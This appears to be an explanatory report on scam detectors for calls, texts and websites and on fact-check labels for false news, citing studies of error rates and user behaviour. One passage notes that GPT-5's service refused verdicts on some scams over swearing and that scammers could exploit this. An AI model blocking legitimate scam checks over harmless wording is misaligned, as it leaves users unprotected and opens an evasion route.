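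The same researchers measured false alarms on a second collection of conversations. Their detector flagged 126 of 128 scams and 4 of 150 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Most of the scams were caught only because the software read the whole conversation. When it judged each message by itself, it caught 32.

Most of the harmless conversations were nothing like a scam, so the team wrote 76 more that start like one but turn out to be innocent, such as a recruiter's first message, a genuine fraud alert from a bank or a relative asking for help. The detector wrongly flagged five of the 76 (6.6%). With so few conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 14.5%.

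| Harmless conversation | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 2 (of 10) |
| Family member asking for help | 1 |
| Talk about finance or cryptocurrency | 1 |
| Arranging a gift card | 1 |
| Recruiter, bank alert, marketplace or customer support | 0 |

All four false alarms in the earlier test were also wrong-number conversations. These errors are understandable, because a stranger who keeps chatting after texting the wrong person is behaving just as many scammers do. They also suggest that the detector could recognise romance scams by the sixth message because it flags friendly strangers in general.

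Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound on false alarms in everyday use. The sample is too small to support that, but they are right that most real conversations would be easier than those tested. Even a low false-alarm rate matters if scams are uncommon. If one in 20 conversations with an unknown sender were a scam, about two thirds of warnings would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and fewer than half at 6.6%.

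*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026) reports a much wider range of errors. The team collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit. They asked four language models whether the text looked like a scam, using a one-line question much as an ordinary user might. They then asked the same question about ordinary chats from another collection.

The worst false-alarm rate came from a small model that its developer had trained specifically to detect fraud, using invented fraud transcripts. It flagged 60.2% of the ordinary chats as scams. Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, wrongly flagging 0.5% of the ordinary chats and missing 6.9% of the scams, but it takes up 120 gigabytes, far more than a phone's memory. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, missed 18.8% of the scams. The service that runs it also gave no verdict on about 4% of the scams because of "inappropriate content"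 such as swearing, so a scammer could avoid the check by adding a few swear words.

These figures may overstate the models' accuracy because the ordinary chats were friendly discussions of set topics, which are easier to tell from scams than a text from an unknown plumber. They may also understate it, because the scams the models missed most often were wrong-number messages, and some of those, such as "Hi, is this Anna?", show no sign of fraud until the sender tries to get something.

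These laboratory systems are not the software that Google, Samsung or the Korean operators have put on phones, so the laboratory error rates cannot replace the missing figures. The results do show how much error rates can vary between models that perform the same task. Companies that sell such detectors know, or could find out, where their products fall in that range.

### Sending messages to a larger model

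In October 2026 Google announced Enhanced protection, an optional setting for Google Messages meant to get around the limits of small models. It will send the context of conversations with unknown senders to larger Gemini models in Google's data centres. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the phone will also use current information from the web to assess unfamiliar links before the user opens them.

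Users who turn this on give up the simplest privacy protection, that their messages never leave the phone. In its place Google offers Private AI Compute, which encrypts the messages on their way to a sealed-off part of its data centres. Google says nobody can see them there, including Google itself. Encryption alone cannot guarantee this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a server has to decrypt a conversation before a language model can process it. The promise therefore depends on the hardware and software that seal off the server, and on Google keeping them in place. Android 17 adds a similar hardware barrier around AI software on the phone, according to Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026).

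The other people in a conversation can't choose whether the phone checks it for scams. Some unknown senders are scammers, but others include a new doctor, someone from a dating app or a journalist's source.

Even so, the exchange seems reasonable for many people. The setting is optional, it leaves out conversations with contacts, and the slow, friendly scams that small models are worst at detecting can cost victims their savings. It makes more sense for someone who has recently lost money to a scam, and so stands to benefit more than most, than for a lawyer or a journalist, whose risks are greater. Google has not said how many more scams the larger models catch, and users would need that figure to decide.

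Replacing names and account numbers with placeholders before sending a call to the server looks like a better compromise between privacy and accuracy than sending only a summary. Wang and colleagues found that placeholders hardly reduced the accuracy of large models. They also had a small model summarise each call without personal details and sent only the summary to the server. The large models then classified 86% to 89% of the calls correctly but missed about a quarter of the scams, because the summaries often left out the cues that revealed the scam.

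### Whether people act on the warnings

There is very little evidence about what people do when a warning interrupts a real call. Google says that people who tried the call detector before its general release reported in a survey that the alerts had made them more cautious and helped them avoid scams. Google published no numbers, and people who volunteer to test a scam detector are probably more alert to scams than most.

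*"It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment"*, by Shen and colleagues (2025), is one of the best-known research papers on live warnings. According to Wang and colleagues, it studies a detector that reads call transcripts, and its main finding is a trade-off between the software's accuracy and speed, although the title suggests a study of users' experience. A detector that waits for more of the conversation makes fewer mistakes, but by then the victim may have read out the password.

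Adnan and colleagues asked people about their message detector in two studies. In one, with 100 participants, people said they were often unsure whether a conversation was a scam. In the other, 45 people reported more trust in AI scam detection, and more confidence in themselves, after using the system, but there was no comparison group. People who become more confident without getting better at spotting scams may also be easier to deceive.

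### Checking with the bank instead

Majik B. settled the question by opening his bank's app. Google plans to have Android make a similar check automatically. Under a scheme for verified financial calls, Android works with participating banks' apps to check whether the bank placed an incoming call. If the bank did not, Android ends the call and alerts the customer, according to Pogorelec.

This check avoids most of the difficulties of judging speech. The bank knows whether it placed the call, so no software has to listen to the conversation, and a more persuasive script does not help the scammer. The customer does not have to decide, under pressure from a convincing caller, whether to believe a warning. The check also does not depend on phone companies' call signatures, about half of which are lost or never attached.

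However, it covers far fewer scams. The bank has to take part, and the customer probably needs its app. Android must also recognise that a caller is claiming to be the bank. If it relies on the number displayed, a scammer could avoid the check by calling from an ordinary number and claiming to be from the bank. Scammers can also pose as someone other than a bank. In South Korea, callers posing as institutions accounted for 57% of voice phishing cases in 2025 and 79% of the losses, according to ZDNet Korea. Many of those callers pretend to be prosecutors or police officers, so a similar check for public authorities could be at least as valuable there.

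A wrongly blocked call would also be more serious than a mistaken warning, because Android hangs up. If a bank hires an outside call centre and does not record its calls properly, customers might never hear a genuine fraud alert. Banco do Brasil, one of the participants, says the collaboration has already helped stop fraudulent calls, but does not say how many, or how many genuine calls were cut off by mistake.

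Google has also begun to add protections around specific actions that scammers ask for, regardless of what the scammers say. *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025) describes a British trial in which the phone intervenes when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing the screen with an unknown caller. Another protection blanks out login and payment fields during screen sharing, and since October 2026 Android has been extending it to web pages in Chrome. A third, due on Pixels and some other phones in early December, shows a warning when someone enters a code that would forward their calls, before the code takes effect. A scammer could use forwarded calls to collect one-time passwords.

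In May 2025 KT agreed with the Korea Federation of Banks to share its scam detections with banks, which can then watch the customer's account and block a withdrawal. This could protect someone who ignored the phone's warning and stayed on the line. It also makes false alarms more harmful, because a bank could refuse to release a customer's money after an ordinary call about a bill sounded suspicious.

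## Browser warnings about scam websites

Many scams that begin with a call or a text end on a website where the victim types in a password or pays, so the browser can still intervene. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google Safe Browsing to identify dangerous sites, and Microsoft Edge uses Microsoft Defender SmartScreen. Both services are on by default, unlike Google's call detector, and together they cover more than 90% of web browsing.

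### How a browser checks an address

Until 2024, Chrome normally compared each address with a blocklist stored on the user's device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. By then most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to Google (2024), so many appeared and disappeared between updates. Chrome now checks addresses against a list on Google's server, which Google can update as soon as it finds an unsafe site.

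Asking a server about every page could reveal to Google what people read. To prevent that, Chrome converts the page's web address into a hash, a fixed-length code, and keeps only the first part. It encrypts this fragment and sends it to a relay run by Fastly, a separate company. Fastly removes the user's IP address and forwards the fragment to Google, which decrypts it. For every listed site whose hash starts with that fragment, Google returns the full hash, and Chrome looks for an exact match. Google therefore receives only a fragment that many web addresses share, without learning who sent it, and Fastly can't read the fragment.

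If the server repeatedly fails to answer, Chrome goes back to the stored list for a while.

SmartScreen focuses its live checks on new and unfamiliar sites, where abuse is more likely. Once it identifies a scam, it can protect users worldwide within minutes, according to Microsoft's *Stand up to scareware with scareware blocker*.

A blocklist contains only sites that somebody has already confirmed as dangerous. Chrome users can also turn on Enhanced Protection, which sends Google the addresses they visit and a small sample of page content. Google's software uses these to judge pages that are not yet on the list. For example, it can recognise a page that imitates a delivery company at an address the company doesn't own.

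Ackerman and Li (2025) report in *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* that more than a billion people had turned on Chrome's Enhanced Protection setting by February 2025. They write that it makes people "two times as safe" from phishing and other scams as the standard setting, but don't say how Google measured safety. The figure could mean that these users reach half as many scam pages without a warning. The size of the benefit would then depend on how many scams the standard setting misses.

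### Detectors inside the browser

In May 2025 Google added its small language model, Gemini Nano, to Enhanced Protection on desktop computers. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how it works. It targets fake technical-support pages, which claim that the visitor's computer has a virus and urge the visitor to phone for help or install software. Some fill the screen and disable the keyboard.

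Chrome runs the model only when it detects a trigger typical of these scams, such as an attempt to take control of the keyboard. The model runs on the user's computer and extracts a few signals from the page, such as what the page is meant to get the visitor to do. Chrome sends those signals to Safe Browsing, which combines them with other information about the site to decide whether the page is probably a scam. If so, Chrome covers the page with a warning.

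Because the model runs in the browser, it examines the page the visitor sees, which helps against pages that hide from Google's scanners. It can also warn the first person to open a new scam page, before Google has scanned the page. Google later adds newly discovered sites to the blocklist that protects standard users.

The trigger limits which scams the model can catch. A fake investment platform doesn't need to take control of the keyboard, so the model would probably never check it. Bawa and colleagues planned to extend the model to fake parcel-tracking and road-toll pages.

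Google uses another on-device model in Chrome for Android to check notifications, which websites can keep sending after the user has left. When the model flags a notification, Chrome hides it and lets the user unsubscribe or view it anyway, according to *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh, 2025).

Edge also has a detector for full-screen scare pages. It compares the image on the screen with thousands of sample scams, without sending the image anywhere. The detector is on by default on most Windows and Mac computers, while Chrome's model runs only for people who have turned on Enhanced Protection.

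The best evidence on Edge's detector is in Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025). When someone reported a scam that the detector had caught, SmartScreen then blocked it for 50 other people on average. But reports came slowly. One scam page posed as the police, accused visitors of crimes and demanded payment to unlock their computers, and 30% of the people it targeted had seen it before the first report arrived.

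The same scam later reappeared on a new site, and this time SmartScreen began blocking it after it had reached 5% of its targets. Microsoft credits a faster process for handling reports. That may be right, but the comparison covers only one scam on two sites, and the second time Microsoft already knew what the page looked like.

In November 2025 Microsoft added a way for Edge to alert SmartScreen without anyone having to file a report. It was off at first, but Microsoft intended to turn it on for everyone who uses SmartScreen. Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the detector.

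### How many new scam sites the browsers flag

The field test of ReDence, the scam-website detector described in the first section, is a rare outside check on browser warnings. From 1 to 28 October 2026, Kaur and colleagues followed a public stream of newly issued security certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections. The stream covered 21.7 million domains. ReDence examined 552,809 live websites among them, and the team confirmed 4,042 of those as scams.

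As soon as ReDence identified a site, the team opened it in Edge and in Chrome with Enhanced Protection on. They also tried two popular browser extensions, Malwarebytes Browser Guard and Norton Safe Web, and kept revisiting the site for up to seven days.

| Tool | All scam sites, at first | Credential phishing, at first | Other scams, at first | All scam sites, within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
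| Chrome | 16.3% | 44.1% | 7.9% | 33.0% |
| Edge | 15.2% | 41.6% | 7.3% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 36.8% | 9.7% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% | 46.1% |
| At least one of the four | 27.5% | 61.2% | 17.4% | Not reported |

Whether a site was flagged depended more on the type of scam than on the tool. Chrome was more than five times as likely to flag a credential-phishing site as any other kind, and the other tools showed a similar pattern. A phishing page has to resemble a real bank or delivery company, so software can compare it with the original, but there is no original to compare with a fake roofing firm. Chrome initially flagged 44.1% of the sites that impersonated banks or card companies but only 4.8% of the home-improvement scams.

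Most of the sites belonged to the neglected kinds, since 3,108 of the 4,042 did not try to steal login details. These sites included most of the fake shops, investment platforms and employers.

The browsers flagged technical-support scams, which both companies' built-in detectors target, more often than most other scams. Chrome flagged 34.2% of them at first and Edge 37.9%. The built-in detectors may not be the reason, because about two thirds of these sites were also credential phishing, which the browsers catch more often anyway. The team also controlled Chrome with software, and the automated copy may not have had Gemini Nano installed.

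Chrome was also slow to flag the scam sites it missed at first. Among those it flagged within the week, the median delay appears to have been about 30 hours for bank-impersonation sites and was 78 hours for investment scams. Faster lookups would have made little difference, because the sites were not yet on the list. Many sites also lasted much longer than the ten minutes that Google considers typical of unsafe sites, and 58.7% were still online after seven days. Google's figure probably includes many disposable phishing and malware pages, whereas a fake shop needs time to attract customers.

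The seven-day figures may overstate what the tools would catch on their own, because the team reported every site to all four as soon as ReDence found it. Chrome flagged about 675 more sites during the week, and Google confirmed that the reports had helped it identify 83 of them. Without those 83, Chrome would have flagged about 31% of the sites by the end of the week, or fewer if the reports led to more flags than Google acknowledged.

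Reporting the websites to their hosting companies seems to have achieved more. The share of sites that were offline rose from 17.7% to 41.3%, or by about 950 sites, and hosting companies confirmed that the reports had contributed to 583 removals. Taking a site down protects every visitor, whatever browser they use and whether or not they heed warnings. But 27 of the 71 companies never replied.

These results don't give the browsers' overall detection rates, because the sample contains only scams that ReDence found and so omits any that Chrome flagged but ReDence missed. The sample also leaves out fraudulent pages on established sites, such as social networks. It counts every site equally, although some probably had thousands of visitors and others had none. If Google finds the busiest scams first, Chrome protects a larger share of potential victims than 16.3%. Google could show whether it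 does by publishing how many people had visited each scam site before Chrome first flagged it.

Still, the study shows that software can find many scam sites that the major browsers miss, without much computing power. ReDence ran on two workstations and took a median of 44 seconds per site. That is too slow to check a page while somebody waits for it to open, but fast enough to add sites to a blocklist. Google and Microsoft have far more computing power. They may also have reason to be more cautious, because Google's list reaches billions of devices and a mistaken entry can turn customers away from an honest business.

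### What the laboratory rates failed to predict

ReDence's laboratory false-alarm rate of 3.1% was a poor guide to its performance on the live sites, and its detection rate of 98% may have been one too:

| | Implied by the laboratory rates | Observed or estimated in the field |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 17,000 | 12 |
| Missed scams | About 80 | About 270, from one miss in a sample of 2,000 |

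Part of the explanation is that the harmless test sites resembled scams. Of the 47 false alarms in the laboratory, 14 were for new online shops with few reviews and little history. Ten were for small lenders in India, Germany, Brazil and South Africa that published little about themselves. The rest were for genuine prize draws with countdown clocks, home-improvement firms with outdated addresses, and travel sites that passed customers to another company for booking. A false-alarm rate of 3.1% may be about right for businesses like these, while the rate for ordinary websites is close to zero.

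This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, 12 false alarms would mean there were fewer than 400 honest businesses that looked like scams among more than half a million new websites. A month of new sites surely includes more new shops than that, so the people who checked ReDence's findings may have missed some of its mistakes. In the team's timed test, human coders wrongly flagged four of 60 harmless sites, so an inexperienced shop owner's sparse website could fool both the software and the reviewer.

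The estimate of missed scams is even less certain. If the laboratory rate had held, a sample of 2,000 sites would have had about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one missed scam, so finding one is compatible with that rate. If the team had checked 20,000 sites and found ten misses, the plausible range for the total number of missed scams would have narrowed to roughly 130 to 500.

The true number could also be higher if the people who checked the 2,000 sites missed scams among them. In the timed test, the coders judged ten of the 60 scams harmless and could not decide about another 13.

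Browsers and ReDence can both miss a scam because the incriminating part isn't on the website's public pages. Nine of ReDence's 31 misses in the laboratory were job sites that looked ordinary but sent applicants to WhatsApp or Telegram, where the recruiter asked for a fee. Seven were investment sites that asked for a deposit only after users registered. A phone-based detector that reads messages might catch the recruiter, but it would have to work in WhatsApp and Telegram.

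A false-alarm rate measured in a laboratory depends on the mix of harmless sites in the test. Predicting how often a detector will err in daily use requires knowing how common each kind of site is and the error rate for each. The owner of an honest new shop would also need the rate for new shops, because a detector with a low average error rate can still make most of its mistakes on small businesses.

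### What people do when a warning appears

A browser warning works only if the person turns back. In two early laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through an older Firefox warning about a site's security certificate. But more than 40% of participants in one of the studies said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

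Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured behaviour in ordinary browsing instead. They counted what happened after more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in mid-2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people overrode:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Malware (harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
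| Security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded phishing warnings, even in the browser where they worked less well. People ignored certificate warnings much more often, and false alarms may be one reason. A certificate warning appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often someone has just set up the server badly. By contrast, Akhawe and Felt considered the false-alarm rate for phishing and malware warnings negligible. Chrome also showed certificate warnings 43 times as often as phishing warnings, so people had many chances to learn that they could ignore one without harm.

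The difference between the browsers is harder to interpret. Firefox's certificate warning looked more alarming and took more clicks to override, but Firefox also saved each override permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. One person who repeatedly visited the same badly configured site could therefore add many overrides to Chrome's total and only one to Firefox's. Chrome also did not let people proceed to certain important sites with certificate errors, and its override rate excludes those cases. That exclusion alone could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

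Trust in a familiar site may lead people to ignore a warning. The rate at which Chrome users clicked through malware warnings varied from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week. At the time, Chrome blocked a whole page if one advertisement on it came from a dangerous source, and Akhawe and Felt suspected that people disbelieved warnings about well-known websites. Similarly, someone who has spent weeks talking to a supposed investment adviser may trust that person more than a browser's scam warning.

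Technical skill did not seem to help. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, overrode 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The Linux users may have been overconfident, or some may have opened the pages deliberately to study them.

Better design can change behaviour without making people better informed. In 2014 Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that the safe choice was a prominent button and the option to proceed was harder to find. The share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. The redesign was also meant to help people understand the threat, but it didn't. That hardly matters when the warning is correct, but people who don't understand a warning have no good way to tell when it is wrong.

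The phishing figures date from 2013, and no comparable public measurement seems to have replaced them. If they still roughly hold, the main weakness of browser warnings about new scam sites is that browsers miss most of the sites, rather than that people ignore the warnings. If Chrome flags 16.3% of the new scam sites that people visit, and people turn back at 82% of the warnings, then the warnings stop about 13% of those visits. That share would rise to 16.3% if people always turned back, and to about 27% if Chrome instead flagged twice as many sites.

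### Repeated warnings

If browsers flagged twice as many sites, people would see more warnings and could pay less attention to each one. Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday the students chose, installed and ranked three phone apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had tested them on these four.

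At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw warnings with changing colours, symbols and animations rejected 76%. A second experiment, which used brain scans and eye tracking over five days, also found that attention declined with repetition, but more slowly when the design varied. Attention partly recovered overnight.

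The fall from 87% to 55% occurred among students who saw nearly five notices a day, almost two thirds of which listed only harmless permissions. A similar fall would be alarming for browser warnings, but phishing warnings are much rarer. In the 2013 data, the copies of Chrome that showed any phishing warnings showed fewer than two each, on average, in about five weeks, which is probably too few for much habituation to those warnings alone.

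But people may also become habituated to browser warnings by seeing other notifications. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), which reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings that resemble them, and can affect even warnings the person has never seen before. Someone who dismisses cookie requests all day may dismiss a scam warning just as automatically. The effect was weaker when the warning looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different action.

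*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports on more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who answered questions just after seeing a real warning. The users gave many different reasons for proceeding, depending on the situation, and no single problem such as habituation stood out. The study concludes that designers will have to fix many small misunderstandings.

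These findings conflict less than they seem to, because habituation is largely unconscious. A person who proceeds out of habit may sincerely give another reason, such as having used the site before. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people misunderstand than of how much attention they paid. The experiments measure attention better, but only Vance and colleagues followed participants for weeks, and the task gave those students a reason to keep installing apps.

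Designers also have to decide how often to repeat a warning that someone has already overridden. Weinberger and Felt point out that if a person believes a warning is a false alarm, repeating it undermines trust in the browser without making the person safer. But if the browser never repeats the warning, someone who overrode it by mistake won't be prompted to reconsider. They tested six policies over several months, and Chrome adopted a compromise of waiting a week before repeating an overridden certificate warning. A week may be too long for a fake investment site, where a victim can deposit more money every day and may begin to have doubts after the first payment.

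If Google and Microsoft start flagging more fake shops and investment sites, the accuracy of those warnings will matter as much as their number. People heeded phishing warnings in 2013, when nearly all of them were correct. A browser could reserve its full-page warning for sites that are almost certainly scams, and show a milder message on new shops with no track record. The milder message would have to look different from a cookie request, or many shoppers would close it without reading it.

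## Whether labels on false news change what people believe

Labels on false news stories are harder to make work than scam warnings, because they have to change what people believe and the change has to last. A scam warning only has to get the shopper to close the page or the customer to hang up. The money is then safe, so it hardly matters what that person believes a week later.

Researchers judge labels by whether people believe the labelled claim, whether they would share it, and whether they shift towards more reliable news sources. A label can succeed on one measure without succeeding on the others. Someone may stop sharing a story to avoid embarrassment but still believe it, or reject one story but keep reading the site that published it.

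### Belief and sharing

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Some saw fact-checkers' warnings on a high proportion of the false posts, and others saw none. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that the labels reduced belief in false posts by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. These reductions are relative, so if 30 people in 100 would believe a false story without a label, about 22 would believe it with one.

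Even the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least believed and shared headlines less when they were labelled, according to MIT's Sloan School of Management. Labels had a weaker effect on this group, but the researchers saw no sign that they strengthened false beliefs.

People in a survey look at every headline and answer moments after seeing the label, but on a real social network they may scroll past it. Effects measured on social networks tend to be much smaller, although the largest field studies tested general reminders, and a label that identifies a particular story as false should do more. Glauser describes two studies of advertisements that asked people to consider whether a story was accurate before sharing it. Neither study measured belief. On Facebook, in a study of 33 million users, the advertisements reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.6% among people who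 had shared some before, but the researchers tracked behaviour for only an hour afterwards. On Twitter, the reduction was up to 6.3% over days to weeks.

### The NewsGuard trial

NewsGuard is a browser extension that puts a coloured shield next to news sites in search results and social media feeds. Journalists give each site an overall score from 0 to 100 based on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects its errors. A site that scores below 60 gets a red shield.

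In mid-2020, Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested the extension in people's own browsers (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). They offered a randomly chosen group of American adults an incentive to install it, and compared them with a control group three to four weeks later. In all, 3,337 people completed both surveys, and 968 participants also shared records of the websites they visited.

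On average, the labels had no detectable effect. People in the NewsGuard group read as much news from unreliable sites as the control group, trusted the media no more, and were just as likely to believe six false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The trial was large enough to detect effects as small as about 9% of a standard deviation for browsing and 7% for attitudes.

Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% of those who shared their browsing records had not visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial. The shields rate publishers, not individual claims, so someone who heard a false claim about COVID-19 from a friend would have seen no label. It is also unclear how many people used the extension. Aslett and colleagues report that 95% of the treatment group passed a check that it was installed, but elsewhere give an installation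 rate of about 57%. If the lower figure is right, the averages understate the effect on people who had the labels.

The exception was the tenth of participants who read the least reliable news. The average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% during the trial, and was 8.6% above its starting level in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging and the free shields stopped showing ratings. These participants may have learned which sites to avoid. The result could also plausibly be due to chance, because the group had only about 97 people, split between treatment and control, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. A trial that recruited only heavy readers of unreliable sites would be a much better test.

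### Claims without a label

Checkers can't examine everything, so most false claims carry no label. If some stories have warnings, readers may assume the others have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and tested it in two experiments.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines received an average accuracy rating of 0.220 in the group that saw no tags. In the group that saw tags, the average was 0.187 for tagged false headlines and 0.229 for untagged ones. The rise for untagged headlines was tiny, but the benefit of the tags was small too. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that checkers had verified the headline.

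The second experiment used a large red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. This time the effect was bigger:

| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" stamps on three quarters of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% would share |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% would share | 36.2% would share |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% would share | 44.5% would share |

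The participants had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more. Let t be the share of headlines that are true and c the share that checkers have examined. If the checkers never make mistakes and stamp every false headline they examine, then:

share of unstamped headlines that are true = t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c))

In the experiment, half the headlines were true, and participants read in the instructions that checkers had examined 75% of all the headlines, so 80% of the unstamped ones were true. But the other 20%, which were false, also looked more credible.

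On a social network where checkers reach one story in 100, the same formula gives barely more than 50%, so readers should learn almost nothing from a missing label. This suggests the problem is smaller in practice than in the experiment, although readers may not know how few stories the checkers reach. If the effects in the table stayed the same at any level of coverage, stamps would have to cover at least about a third of false headlines to reduce the total sharing of them.

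When Pennycook and colleagues also put "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines for another group, the effect on unstamped headlines disappeared and even slightly reversed. A missing stamp then clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. Bots that answer on request can avoid the problem in a similar way, because a person who forwards a rumour to Cofacts and finds no match knows that it is still unchecked.

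Coverage is also a weakness of the notes that users write on social networks, such as Community Notes on X. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers with a similar system. A note appears prominently only if people from across the political spectrum approve it. This guards against partisan notes, but false posts stay unlabelled when the two sides can't agree, and they can spread while a note waits for votes. Even Cofacts, which needs no such agreement, often takes more than a day to reply. AI could write notes faster, and Human Progress' *LLMs show promising capabilities for fact checking on social media* describes a three-month field test of AI-written notes on X, but those notes would still have to wait for votes. AI may also reduce the supply of notes. Submissions fell substantially around the time X launched its Grok chatbot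 account in March 2025, according to Glauser, though the timing alone doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall.

### When the label is wrong

A mistaken label on a true story can leave the reader believing something false, while a mistaken scam warning usually just makes someone miss a phone call or a purchase. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, who relied on labels whether or not the labels were correct. Horne and Nevo argue that this habit is sensible, because the labels people are used to come from human checkers and are mostly right. The habit becomes risky if less accurate software starts producing the labels.

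Lim's experiment in Singapore shows how far people follow wrong labels. Participants saw 16 labelled headlines in a mock WhatsApp chat with a fact-checking bot, and half the labels were deliberately wrong. Participants judged 71% of the correctly labelled headlines correctly, but only 47% of the wrongly labelled ones. Without unlabelled headlines for comparison, the experiment can't show how much correct labels helped or how much wrong ones hurt.

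The bot attributed its labels to the Singapore government, The Straits Times newspaper or an AI system, or named no source. Participants said they trusted the government most and AI least, yet their judgements matched labels attributed to AI 68% of the time and those attributed to the government only 58%. One reason may be that many of the headlines were about the government itself, such as a false claim that it had spent billions on extravagant public projects. People who generally trust a government may still doubt what it says about itself.

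The AI was also the most harmful source when it was wrong. On a four-point scale, participants' accuracy averaged 3.02 with a correct AI label and 2.33 with a wrong one, the largest gap for any source. The headlines came from 2019 to 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot and seen one make mistakes, so people may treat AI labels differently now.

### Fact-checks by chatbots

The first large experiment with a real chatbot was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it labelled only three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

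The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. ChatGPT's checks did not improve it, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, mostly by persuading people to believe true headlines. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by about nine points, though there were only two such headlines.

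ChatGPT's results also show the base-rate problem. It caught 90% of the false headlines and wrongly flagged 20% of the true ones. If one headline in 20 were false, only about one in five of its "false" verdicts would be correct. A larger share would be correct for people who ask only about stories they already doubt.

Newer models make far fewer such errors. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, used GPT-5.1 with web search and told it to consult fact-checking sites where possible. It correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale before and after questioning a chatbot about them. Participants in the first experiment used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, while those in the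 second chose one.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A chatbot therefore raises trust in true news only if it is right about that news more often than it is wrong. GPT-5.1 was right about true headlines far more often than it was wrong, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 was right about three and wrong about four. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The method may explain some of the rest, because people who rate the same headline before and after a fact-check can guess what the researchers expect. In addition, the study by He and colleagues measured trust,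 which is close to belief but not identical.

People lowered their trust in false headlines by similar amounts whether or not they thought the chatbot shared their political views. But when given a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If the two chatbots made different mistakes, liberals and conservatives could come to believe different false claims.

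X users already have something like this choice, since they can ask questions of accounts run by Grok and Perplexity, another AI service. *@Grok Is This True?* (2025) reports on nearly 1.7 million fact-checking requests in English between February and September 2025. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. When both services checked the same post, they agreed 53% of the time, and in 14% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false.

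The Grok account agreed with human fact-checkers 55% of the time on a set of 100 posts, and Perplexity agreed with them 58% of the time. The human checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the AI checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to it.

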